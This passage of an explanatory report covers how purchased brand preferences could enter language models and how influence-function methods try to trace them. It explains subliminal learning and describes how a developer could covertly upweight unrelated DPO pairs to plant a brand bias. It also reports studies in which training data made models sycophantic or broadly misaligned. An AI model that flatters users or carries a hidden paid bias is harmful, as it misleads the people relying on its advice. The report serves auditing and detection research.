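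That result is suggestive but weak. Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that rated the answers. The test also can't fully separate a shift towards GPT-4o's brand from one away from the pretrained model's favourite. DPO tended to raise brands that were less obvious choices for the pretrained models, so some shift away from the favourite was likely whichever brand GPT-4o favoured.

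The Olmo models do not support the judge explanation. In half of their DPO pairs, an answer from Qwen 3 32B was always marked as better than one from a much smaller model. If brand preferences simply passed from the source of the better answers, Olmo should have moved towards Qwen's brands. The two models moved by −4 and +3 points, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Olmo 3 7B had the largest shift in the study, which remains unexplained.

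The study has other limits. All three models with public training stages come from one developer and share much of their training recipe, so DPO may play a different role in other models. The questions were short and gave no details about the user, while a real customer might mention flat feet or a budget. Claude, which helped run the study and draft the paper, is also one of the models tested and the AI assistant that the models pick most often.

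### Subliminal learning

Other experiments show that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions the thing preferred. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the usual version, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often outputs "cat".

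The effect can be very strong or absent, depending on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cat 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, but 87% of the time when it could change only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than many separate adjustments.

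More data also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set of lists did not work as well as adding different ones. A developer that wanted to pass on a preference through unrelated data would therefore need many different examples, and training on a few of them ten times as often might achieve little. Repetition can work when the training text names the brand openly, since Graf and colleagues got large effects by repeating the same 40 dialogues.

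Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. (LoRA is the usual method for training low-rank adapters.) One student model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 13%, close to the 9% of an untrained model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. However, their title overstates the finding, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a model of 160 million parameters while training all its weights.

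Tang and colleagues also tested how closely the teacher and student must be related for a preference to transfer. They counted a transfer when the student's preference rose above that of every comparison student. When the teacher and student started as identical models, 97% of runs met that standard, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same design but different random starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of runs met it and the median rise was 0.8 points. Some preferences also transferred between models of different sizes and designs, but the effect was usually small.

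Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. If the first model had Tarrow's purchased preference, some of it could pass to the second even if the developer had removed every mention of Tarrow from the examples. The risk would be greatest if both models came from the same pretrained base, and much smaller if the developer had pretrained the second from scratch. The experiments tested preferences for animals in small or medium-sized models, so it is unknown how much of a real brand preference would transfer.

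### Why many weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation called log-linearity. It starts from an instruction s, such as "You love Tarrow shoes", a question p, and a response r. The claim is that the log-probability of the response is approximately a product of two lists of numbers:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

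The list φ(s) depends only on the instruction, and the list ψ(p, r) depends only on the question and response. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each list has about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible instructions and responses. With so few entries, an instruction that changes answers about shoes must also slightly change the probabilities of answers about kettles, tax returns and random numbers.

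Fine-tuning happens without the instruction, so the model starts from φ(∅), the list for an empty instruction. In lecture notes on the theory, Syla and Li (2026) describe fine-tuning as moving that list in the direction of the sum of all the training examples' ψ lists. If that sum points even partly from φ(∅) towards φ(s), the finished model behaves somewhat as though it had received the instruction.

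This explains how the cat-loving teacher passes its preference to the student. The teacher generated its number lists under the instruction to love cats, so the lists are on average slightly more probable with that instruction than without it. Each list pushes the student very slightly toward loving cats, and thousands of them together have a noticeable effect.

The theory also predicts that people can find such examples in data that no biased teacher wrote. For a DPO pair with a better answer r⁺ and a worse answer r⁻, Aden-Ali and colleagues calculate

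w = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the better answer with the instruction, and the second measures this without it. Suppose a pair contains two answers about descaling a kettle. If the model favours the better one by 2.1 with the Tarrow instruction and by 2.0 without it, w is 0.1. Training on this pair should make the model slightly more likely to prefer Tarrow, even though the pair has nothing to do with shoes.

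Aden-Ali and colleagues scored ordinary preference data in this way and trained models on only the highest-scoring pairs. They could make a model answer in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish, and could also make it prefer a particular animal. The same pairs worked on models from different families, whereas number lists mostly do not. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They chose 25,000 pairs from 740,000 and made five models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter the user.

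The method does not always work. Feng and colleagues saw no transfer when the DPO setting that keeps the model close to its starting point was weak. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well with ordinary SFT data, because its examples are less varied and tend to push the model in the same direction.

A developer paid by Tarrow could use this method to promote the brand. It could score its existing DPO pairs with the instruction "You love Tarrow shoes" and give the highest-scoring pairs extra weight. None of those pairs would need to mention Tarrow or shoes.

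### Looking for a cause that is spread across the data

The same arithmetic makes a preference nobody paid for hard to trace. Suppose each of Olmo's 260,000 DPO pairs raised the log-probability of recommending Tarrow by one millionth. Together they would raise it by 0.26, enough to increase a recommendation rate from 20% to 26%. Even a perfectly accurate attribution method would give each pair a tiny score, so none would stand out.

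Something similar has happened with sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same Olmo 3 DPO data that Parikh searched for brands. They asked models factual questions, told them that their correct answers were wrong, and counted how often they gave in. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards, yet the data contained no clear examples of giving in. Only 11 of the preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the model had good reason to accept the correction.

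Blank and colleagues then used an attribution method that compares the model's internal activity on each training pair with the change in its activity during DPO. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs that this method ranked highest had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. A random sample of 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the data without reducing the behaviour.

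The researchers found the cause by checking which models wrote the answers. The large Qwen model that wrote many of the answers labeled better was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one that wrote the answers labeled worse. When the researchers trained on that part of the data alone, the rate was 35%. When they kept the same questions and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

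Nobody has reported the same label-swapping test for brands, though the data and models are public. If swapping the labels reversed Olmo's move from Nike to Brooks, the preference would come from a difference between the two sources of answers, even though Olmo did not come to favour the same brands as the larger model.

A search for documents that praise a brand can therefore miss the cause. In Olmo's case, it would find three preferred answers among 260,000 pairs, and deleting them would probably change nothing. Searching open training data for brand names can still reveal cruder paid influence, such as 5,000 repeated reviews. But an investigator also needs to know which models wrote the answers, which models judged them, and how much weight the developer gave to each source.

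There may also be ways to examine a dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues looked for a written instruction that would make an untrained model's answers resemble the data as closely as possible. Given only number lists, their method found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It often succeeded even when a student model trained on the same lists had not picked up the preference. It also worked on preference pairs selected for sycophancy, and it almost always returned a generic instruction for random pairs.

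Recovering an instruction to love Tarrow from a set of answers about kettles would be striking, but Hu and colleagues tested only data that researchers had built to carry a hidden trait, usually a strong one. They warn that a single instruction may describe only a dataset's most prominent effect. Real DPO data teaches a model to be clear, helpful and polite at once, so a slight preference for one shoe company could easily go unnoticed.

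### What to compare Tarrow with

An investigator who cannot retrain the model needs another way to estimate how often a model without purchased influence would recommend Tarrow. Equal treatment of equal products is a poor baseline because ordinary models fall far short of it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, one with a real brand name and nine with invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

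That preference was total, but an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. When the products varied in quality, their ratings, prices and reviews explained 82% of the variation in the rankings, and the brand explained 1.2%. The same bias can therefore look overwhelming or trivial, depending on what other product information the test includes.

Longer and more realistic text gives a result in between. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked four models to rank five product pages, and replaced the brand and product names on one page with invented ones. With every other word unchanged, that page fell an average of 0.44 places. In a separate test of three AI search engines, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the engines search the web did not reduce their preference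 for popular brands.

These results seem to contradict Parikh's, whose models picked other brands over the market leader, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, recorded the first five recommendations in each answer from three models in March 2025. The brand each model recommended most often appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers, averaged over ten topics. For running shoes, that brand was Nike in two models and Brooks in the third. Parikh's models also usually listed the market leader, but then picked something else. Counting mentions tends to reveal a bias towards famous brands, while asking for a single pick often reveals a bias towards specialist ones.

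Market share is also a poor standard, because it would make the models' preference for Signal over WhatsApp look suspicious and a paid preference for a market leader look normal. An earlier version of the same model isn't a safe comparison either, because ordinary training can change scores more than a paid deal does. Tarrow's deal raised its rate by 6 points, while an ordinary DPO stage moved Parikh's scores by 11 to 24.

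Comparing the chatbot with other developers' models is more useful, because it removes preferences that the whole industry shares. Anthropic's preference for Claude stands out clearly in that comparison. The comparison could still raise false suspicion, because a developer may have an unusual preference for reasons unrelated to payment, such as its choice of judge model. It could also miss purchased influence. If several developers use the same judge, a preference that a sponsor bought in that judge could spread to all their models and look like a shared one.

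The investigator could also compare Tarrow with similar brands across the same update. If every specialist running brand rose by about 6 points when the developer released a new model, Tarrow's rise would need no special explanation. If only Tarrow rose, something specific to Tarrow probably changed in the training, though that might be a burst of good reviews for a new shoe rather than a payment.

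## Influence functions on models with billions of parameters

Suppose only Tarrow rose, and the investigator wants to know which training documents caused it. The influence formula can in principle score every document in the corpus, but two of its parts require too much computation to calculate directly for a large model. One is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. The other is the set of gradients for the training documents, because there may be billions of documents and each gradient has an entry for every weight. Researchers have found approximations for both that need less computation, but all of them are less exact.

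### A smaller stand-in for the Hessian

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. The usual approach estimated the effect of the inverse Hessian by repeating a calculation, often thousands of times, for every new question. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached 52 billion parameters by building a compact approximation once per model and reusing it for every question.

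The approximation starts from K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats layers as independent. This leaves one block of the Hessian per layer and removes the entries that link weights in different layers. Many of a language model's weights sit in layers that turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, with one weight for each pair of input and output. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its block would still have about 4 quadrillion entries.

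Within a block, K-FAC uses a convenient fact about gradients. When the model reads one token, the gradient for each weight is the product of two numbers: the input that the weight multiplies, and the sensitivity of the loss to the output that the weight feeds. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the sensitivities vary independently of each other, so the block becomes

G ≈ A ⊗ S

A is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers that records how the inputs vary together. S is a table of 16,000 by 16,000 that does the same for the sensitivities. The symbol ⊗, the Kronecker product, means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. A and S have 272 million entries between them, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole block. (G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of H that treats the model's outputs as changing in straight lines when the weights change.)

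EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, removes some of the error. K-FAC gives a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move and estimates how sharply the loss curves along each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each from the model's own gradients on sample text. For the example layer, that means 64 million measurements, and storing everything takes about five times as much memory as the layer's weights.

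EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, and its directions depend on K-FAC's independence assumption. Grosse and colleagues also scored only the layers that process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. If part of the preference for Tarrow is stored in the attention layers, their scores would miss that part.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out attention lowered an accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 in a test on a very small model, a drop the paper describes as not substantial. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, found that accuracy in a test on an image-generating model varied greatly depending on which layers supplied the gradients.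 Nobody knows which layers matter most for brand preferences.

### Scoring fewer documents

EK-FAC does not reduce the second cost, which is computing a gradient for every document in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues pointed out that this would cost as much as pretraining the model, which in 2023 already cost millions of dollars. Without further shortcuts, each new question would cost the same again.

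Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The simpler one was to run a text search first and score only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the words of the question and answer. They warn that this filter misses cases where a model generalizes between texts with few words in common. It would work well for Tarrow's reviews, which name the brand, but would fail on a preference that came from answers about kettles.

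They also scored a large unfiltered sample for many questions at once. They compressed the questions' gradients so that hundreds would fit in memory, then compared each document's gradient with all of them. The search covered at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens.

A sample is enough if the influence is spread across many documents. A random tenth of the 100 million documents in the Tarrow example would include about 500 of the 5,000 reviews, and a pattern would be easy to see. If the purchase had influenced the model through only 40 documents, the sample would include about four of them.

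Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead scored all the training data from the period when small models learned to copy patterns from earlier in a text, to find which documents had taught them this ability. An investigator with saved checkpoints could similarly look for when the preference for Tarrow appeared and score only the text from around that point, but this would miss anything the model had read earlier.

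### Compressing the gradients

An investigator with many questions would like to compute each document's gradient once and store it, but full gradients are too large. Storing them for 365 million documents and a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 12 million terabytes.

A method called TRAK shortens them by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. Two gradients that pointed in similar directions usually still do afterwards, although finer distinctions become noisy. TRAK then estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients themselves. As Li and colleagues write it, the score is

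score = g(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

where g is a shortened gradient, Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and λI adds a small amount to the diagonal so that the inverse stays stable.

TRAK computes a document's full gradient before shortening it. LoGra, a later method, avoids this by using the same fact as K-FAC. It shortens the inputs and the sensitivities separately before multiplying them. If it reduces each to 64 numbers, the example layer's gradient has 4,096 entries instead of 64 million.

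Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in a method called TrackStar. It processes each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, so that a few weights with large gradients do not dominate.
2. Shorten the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
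3. Correct for curvature, using gradients from both the training data and the questions.
4. Scale the result to a length of one.

The score is then the similarity in direction between the document's processed gradient and the question's.

The last step is useful because long, irrelevant documents tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank too high. But it also discards the size of the effect. If two documents' gradients point the same way and one gradient is a hundred times larger, the influence formula gives its document a hundred times the effect, while TrackStar gives both documents the same score. TrackStar could help an investigator find the Tarrow reviews, but the investigator could not tell from the scores alone that those reviews had raised the recommendation rate by 6 points.

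The curvature correction could also suppress a brand preference, because it reduces the weight of whatever the questions have in common, such as a shared sentence template. This might happen if every question asked about Tarrow, since they would all share the preference for Tarrow. Including comparisons between other brands should reduce this risk.

Chang and colleagues could not remove the loss from projection either. With their largest model, results were still improving when they lengthened the projected gradients to 65,536 numbers, and they stopped there only because the stored gradients already filled 87 terabytes.

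### The scale reached so far

The searches and speed tests below show how model size trades off against the amount of text scored. Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describe free software libraries for attribution.

| Work | Largest model, parameters | Text scored | Purpose |
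|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens | Search for influential text |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | A small part of the pretraining corpus | Search for influential text |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | Search for influential text |
| Quirke and colleagues | 12 billion | 10 million tokens | Speed test |
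| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 512 sequences, about 260,000 tokens | Speed test |

Only Chang and colleagues scored a whole pretraining corpus, for more than 5,000 questions. The other studies either sampled the corpus or measured speed. The Bergson library includes K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar. It can either store gradients for later questions or score documents as it reads them, which needs little storage.

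Liu and colleagues report that their library, using EK-FAC on four Nvidia H200 chips, scored 512-token sequences at 84 per second on a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second on a 110-billion-parameter model. At these rates, scoring a corpus the size of Chang's would take about six weeks on the smaller model and nearly two years on the larger one. A long run would probably go somewhat faster, because the test included the fixed time needed to fit the curvature.

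Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 50 times the parameters and more than 90 times the tokens in Chang's search, and current frontier runs are probably larger. Scoring 15 trillion tokens on even the 110-billion-parameter model would take 4,000 H200 chips about two months. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model could also afford this, but few outside auditors could. An auditor who sampled 1% of the text would need about 1% of the computing time.

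Post-training data is small enough that computing time is hardly an obstacle. Olmo 3's DPO data has 260,000 pairs, or 520,000 answers. If each answer took as long to score as one of the test sequences, the same four chips could score them all in under two hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and in about nine hours for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### How to ask about a brand

An influence function estimates how training documents affect a single number, which must change smoothly with the weights. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of one answer, which here might be "I'd recommend Tarrow". But many documents make that sentence more likely without favouring Tarrow. An advice column about hiking boots could teach the model to answer such questions with "I'd recommend" and a brand name, which would make the same answer more likely for every brand.

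A better quantity is the difference between two brands:

f(θ) = log P(Tarrow | q, θ) − log P(Brooks | q, θ)

Here q is the question plus the opening words of the answer. The gradient of f is the Tarrow gradient minus the Brooks gradient, so each document's score is its influence on Tarrow minus its influence on Brooks. Suppose the advice column raises both log-probabilities by 0.010, while a Tarrow review raises Tarrow's by 0.004 and Brooks's by 0.001. A search using only Tarrow's log-probability would rank the advice column first, but when f is used, the column scores zero and the review scores 0.003.

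One pair of sentences is a narrow test, so the investigator should average f over many phrasings of the question, several rival brands, and, if the question lists the brands, both orders. Bergson can average gradients over many questions, so the search need not take much longer. With TrackStar, the investigator should subtract the two gradients before scaling the result to length one, because scaling them separately would change what the difference means.

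Some commercial influence, such as the treadmill maker's advice to buy "a good treadmill", doesn't involve a choice between two names. For these cases, Quirke and colleagues offer a method borrowed from reinforcement learning. The investigator samples several answers to each question, and another model rates how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The method uses these ratings to weight the answers' gradients, then searches for training data that made highly rated answers more likely. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi, one of the library's authors, and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find the data that had made a model broadly misaligned. Filtering out that data reduced the misalignment as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and in some cases more.

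Kowal, Paulo and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of quantity matters in *Concept Influence* (2026). They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful. The harmful half contained material such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They then searched for the examples that had made the models more "evil", as rated by another language model.

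One search used ordinary influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect the loss on a particular answer. The other used the same formula but replaced the loss with a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity pointed in a direction associated with evil answers. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. When Kowal and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, the search based on the internal direction worked better on every dataset.

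For example, one answer gave advice on violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The ordinary search linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The search based on the internal direction linked it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. A chatbot's answer about running shoes contains many such distractions, such as arch support, prices and marathon training, and a search based on the whole answer could return documents about any of them.

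The internal direction did not always perform best. When Kowal and colleagues filtered a real collection of conversations, it did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions if they kept only a very small share of the data. A much simpler method did best overall in this test. It measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, without estimating how training on the example would change the model. This method was about 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data was on a very different subject from the test questions.

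For Tarrow, the difference in log-probability is probably the better choice. A direction inside the model might represent the brand but not a preference for it, so criticism of Tarrow's shoes could activate that direction as strongly as praise. Kowal's general formula works with any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, including this difference, but no published study appears to have used it to trace a brand preference.

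### What the scores actually estimate

The influence formula assumes that training reaches a minimum, but large models stop short of it. Many settings of their weights would also fit the data about equally well, so there may be no single minimum to follow. Grosse and colleagues rely on 2022 work by Bae and colleagues, which traced the formula's errors on neural networks to five sources. Three of them caused most of the error, and all three came from these two problems.

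Bae and colleagues also worked out what the formula does approximate. Start with the finished weights θˢ, and find the new weights θ that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(new outputs, current outputs) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on its training data, with D measuring the size of each change. The second rewards the model for predicting document z better. The third penalizes moving the weights.

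For Tarrow, this means taking the finished chatbot and nudging it to predict one review slightly better while keeping everything else as it was. The influence score estimates how much the nudge would change the preference. The investigator had a different question, which was how the chatbot would have turned out if training had counted the review once instead of ten times. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the nudge but did not test how well the nudge represents training.

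A document can have a strong effect at one point in training and little effect on the finished model. Chen and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 160 million parameters and, for part of the training, left out the documents that scored highest for the copying ability. The ability emerged later or more weakly, but the models eventually reached a similar level without those documents.

The λ in the third term also affects the scores. Adding it to the curvature, which is called damping, stops the inverse from becoming enormous in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. If the average is 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would be amplified 1,000 times without damping, but only about 10 times with it. Damping therefore reduces the scores most in the directions that should make an obscure brand easy to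 promote. Some reduction is reasonable, since real training may not have had time to move far in a flat direction, but no rule gives the right amount.

Text that the model has learned well may also score lower. Chang and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they searched for passages that had taught their model various facts. When a fact appeared more than 10,000 times in the corpus, a smaller share of the top-ranked passages stated it. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training.

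A further problem is that the combined effect of a group of documents can differ from the sum of their individual scores. If Tarrow's 5,000 reviews mostly repeat each other, removing them all could change a lot even though removing any one would change almost nothing. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another.

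### Which training stages the tools cover

This analysis assumes a single training stage with a single loss. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, even though many of their example answers came from a post-trained assistant. They explain that their scores show why an answer was available to the model before post-training, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another.

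To trace the finished assistant's preference back to pretraining, the formula needs an extra factor. If θ₁ is the weights after pretraining and θ₂ the weights after post-training, the effect of giving a pretraining document extra weight ε is

df/dε = ∇f(θ₂)ᵀ · (∂θ₂/∂θ₁) · (dθ₁/dε)

The last factor is the shift in the pretrained weights, which the ordinary formula estimates. The middle factor describes how much of that shift survives post-training. It can matter a lot, since SFT removed more than 85% of the planted preference in Graf's largest model at the highest dose. A search that scores documents on the pretrained model alone omits this factor, so it could correctly identify the source of a preference that the finished chatbot barely has.

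*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function* extends EK-FAC to models trained in several stages. No one appears to have used such a method to trace a brand preference from pretraining to a finished assistant.

Tools for a single training stage are more developed. Bergson and dattri-LLM handle pretraining and SFT, and Kowal's experiments show that influence scores can guide the removal of SFT data. SFT is the easiest post-training stage to cover because it normally uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

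DPO has a different loss. For a pair with a better answer r⁺ and a worse answer r⁻, the training-example gradient is

−β σ(−βm) [∇log P(r⁺) − ∇log P(r⁻)]

Here m measures how far DPO has raised the better answer relative to the worse one, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns the pair. An investigator could put this gradient into the influence formula, but would also need a new approximation of the curvature, because Grosse and colleagues' EK-FAC calculation depends on the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

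Neither library's paper reports attribution of DPO training. Liu's library can record gradients from an existing training program without changes to its code, so it might work with DPO, but nobody seems to have published a test. The gap matters because Parikh found the largest shifts in brand preference with DPO, and the DPO data is small enough to score in hours.

Attribution is harder still with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues show how to record gradients during one common form of it, but those gradients come from answers the model wrote during training. If Tarrow had paid the developer to adjust the reward so that answers naming its shoes scored slightly higher, the most influential examples would be the chatbot's own recommendations of Tarrow. The investigator would have to look for the cause in the program or model that set the reward, which does not appear in a ranking of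 training examples.

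## How often attribution finds the right documents when the answer is known

Researchers can test an attribution method by training a model themselves. They teach the model something that only certain documents contain, ask about it, and check whether the method ranks those documents first. Three groups published such tests in 2026, with results ranging from perfect to worse than chance.

The tests report recall, the share of the right documents that a method finds, or precision, the share of the documents it returns that are right. Suppose an investigator takes the 5,000 documents that score highest for the Tarrow recommendation and finds 1,000 of the 5,000 Tarrow reviews among them. Recall and precision are both 20%. If the investigator reads only the top ten and nine are Tarrow reviews, precision is 90% but recall is 0.18%. Nine reviews might be enough to start an investigation, but the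 investigator would need to find most of the 5,000 reviews to work out how much extra weight Tarrow bought.

### One fact in fifty wordings

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test called the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. In the main task, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7. The function and value names are new tokens, so the model can only have learned about them from the training documents, which come in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated test files.

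Yu and colleagues then asked for the output of f7, using a phrasing and an input that appear in none of the documents about it. Each attribution method ranked all the training documents by their influence on the answer. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the method's top N. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

The table shows recall for 50 facts as the number of documents per fact rises.

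| Method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 text search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK at its usual size goes from finding nearly every source to finding almost none. The wider version's performance drops much less, so a good part of the decline at the usual size comes from compressing the gradients too far. TrackStar does badly throughout, but Yu and colleagues had to run it without the step that uses the optimizer's records from training, and they estimated its curvature correction from the training documents alone.

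This makes the Tarrow investigation harder. The 5,000 reviews praise the same shoes in different words, so they resemble the right-hand side of the table even before anyone applies a multiplier. A developer could also deliver the extra weight by having a model write nine paraphrases of each review, which would make the resemblance stronger.

However, CATT does not test exact repeats. Without lookalike documents, every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so a document that was the only source for its fact got 200 passes, while each of 50 documents sharing a fact got four. In every column, the model was therefore trained on each fact about 200 times, and only the number of wordings changed. Tarrow's multiplier instead increases the number of repetitions without changing the wordings.

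The left-hand column shows that a method can find a document the model trained on 200 times, but the model trained on every other document in that run 200 times too. CATT doesn't test how a multiplier affects the scores, which would require mixing documents the model trained on ten times with similar documents it trained on once.

### Lookalike documents

In a harder version of the task, Yu and colleagues added one decoy for every real document. Each decoy is a single line that copies the wording of the test question and ends in the right value, but describes a different function. If the question asks for the output of f7, which is v7, the decoy gives v7 as the output of g7. If the question were about the best running shoe, the equivalent decoy for Tarrow would read "The best hiking sock is Tarrow."

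With decoys in the corpus, both versions of TRAK scored between 0 and 0.01 at every number of documents tested. EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06.

Length explains part of this. These methods average a document's score over all its tokens. A decoy has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so the few tokens that match the question make up a much larger share of the decoy.

The rest of TRAK's failure comes from multiplying each document's score by one minus the average probability that the model gives to the document's tokens. This factor was only 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents, which the model had nearly memorized, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the decoys. TRAK therefore gave the decoys about 20 to 30 times as much weight because the model had learned them less well. When a developer upweights a review by counting it ten times, the model learns it better, and this factor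 pushes the review down the ranking.

### Why well-learned words drop out of the score

The same factor is present in nearly every gradient method, because it comes from the loss that developers use in training. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p. The same prediction can also be written as log-odds, f = log[p/(1 − p)], which gives

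−log p = log(1 + e^(−f))

The slope of the right-hand side with respect to f is −(1 − p), so by the chain rule

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the token.

Suppose a model has seen a 200-token Tarrow review many times. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to "Tarrow" where the brand appears, and 0.20 to "drizzle" where the reviewer mentions running in it. Suppose also that, measured with log-odds, the brand name contributes 1 to the match between the review and the question, and "drizzle" contributes 0.05 by accident. Cross-entropy multiplies the brand name's contribution by 0.01 and that of "drizzle" by 0.80, which gives 0.01 and 0.04. "Drizzle" therefore contributes four times as much to the score as the brand name.

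This can hide a multiplier from attribution. Suppose one pass through the reviews would have left the model expecting "Tarrow" with p = 0.90, and ten passes raised this to 0.99. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so the brand name's contribution per copy falls tenfold, which exactly cancels the tenfold weight. Real numbers would not cancel exactly, but the smaller contribution per copy would still counteract the added weight.

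The low score is correct, because another copy of such a well-learned sentence would change the weights very little. But by the end of training, the cross-entropy gradient retains little information about the effect of the earlier copies.

Yu and colleagues propose scoring training documents with the log-odds gradient, which drops the factor, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the example, the log-odds gradient restores the brand name's contribution to 1. Averaging over all 200 tokens would dilute that to 0.005, but averaging over the top ten leaves at least 0.1.

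The changes work much better together than alone. In a test with 50 documents per fact and decoys, a simple method that compares raw gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all of CATT's tasks, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points. EK-FAC found essentially every document in the function task, with or without decoys.

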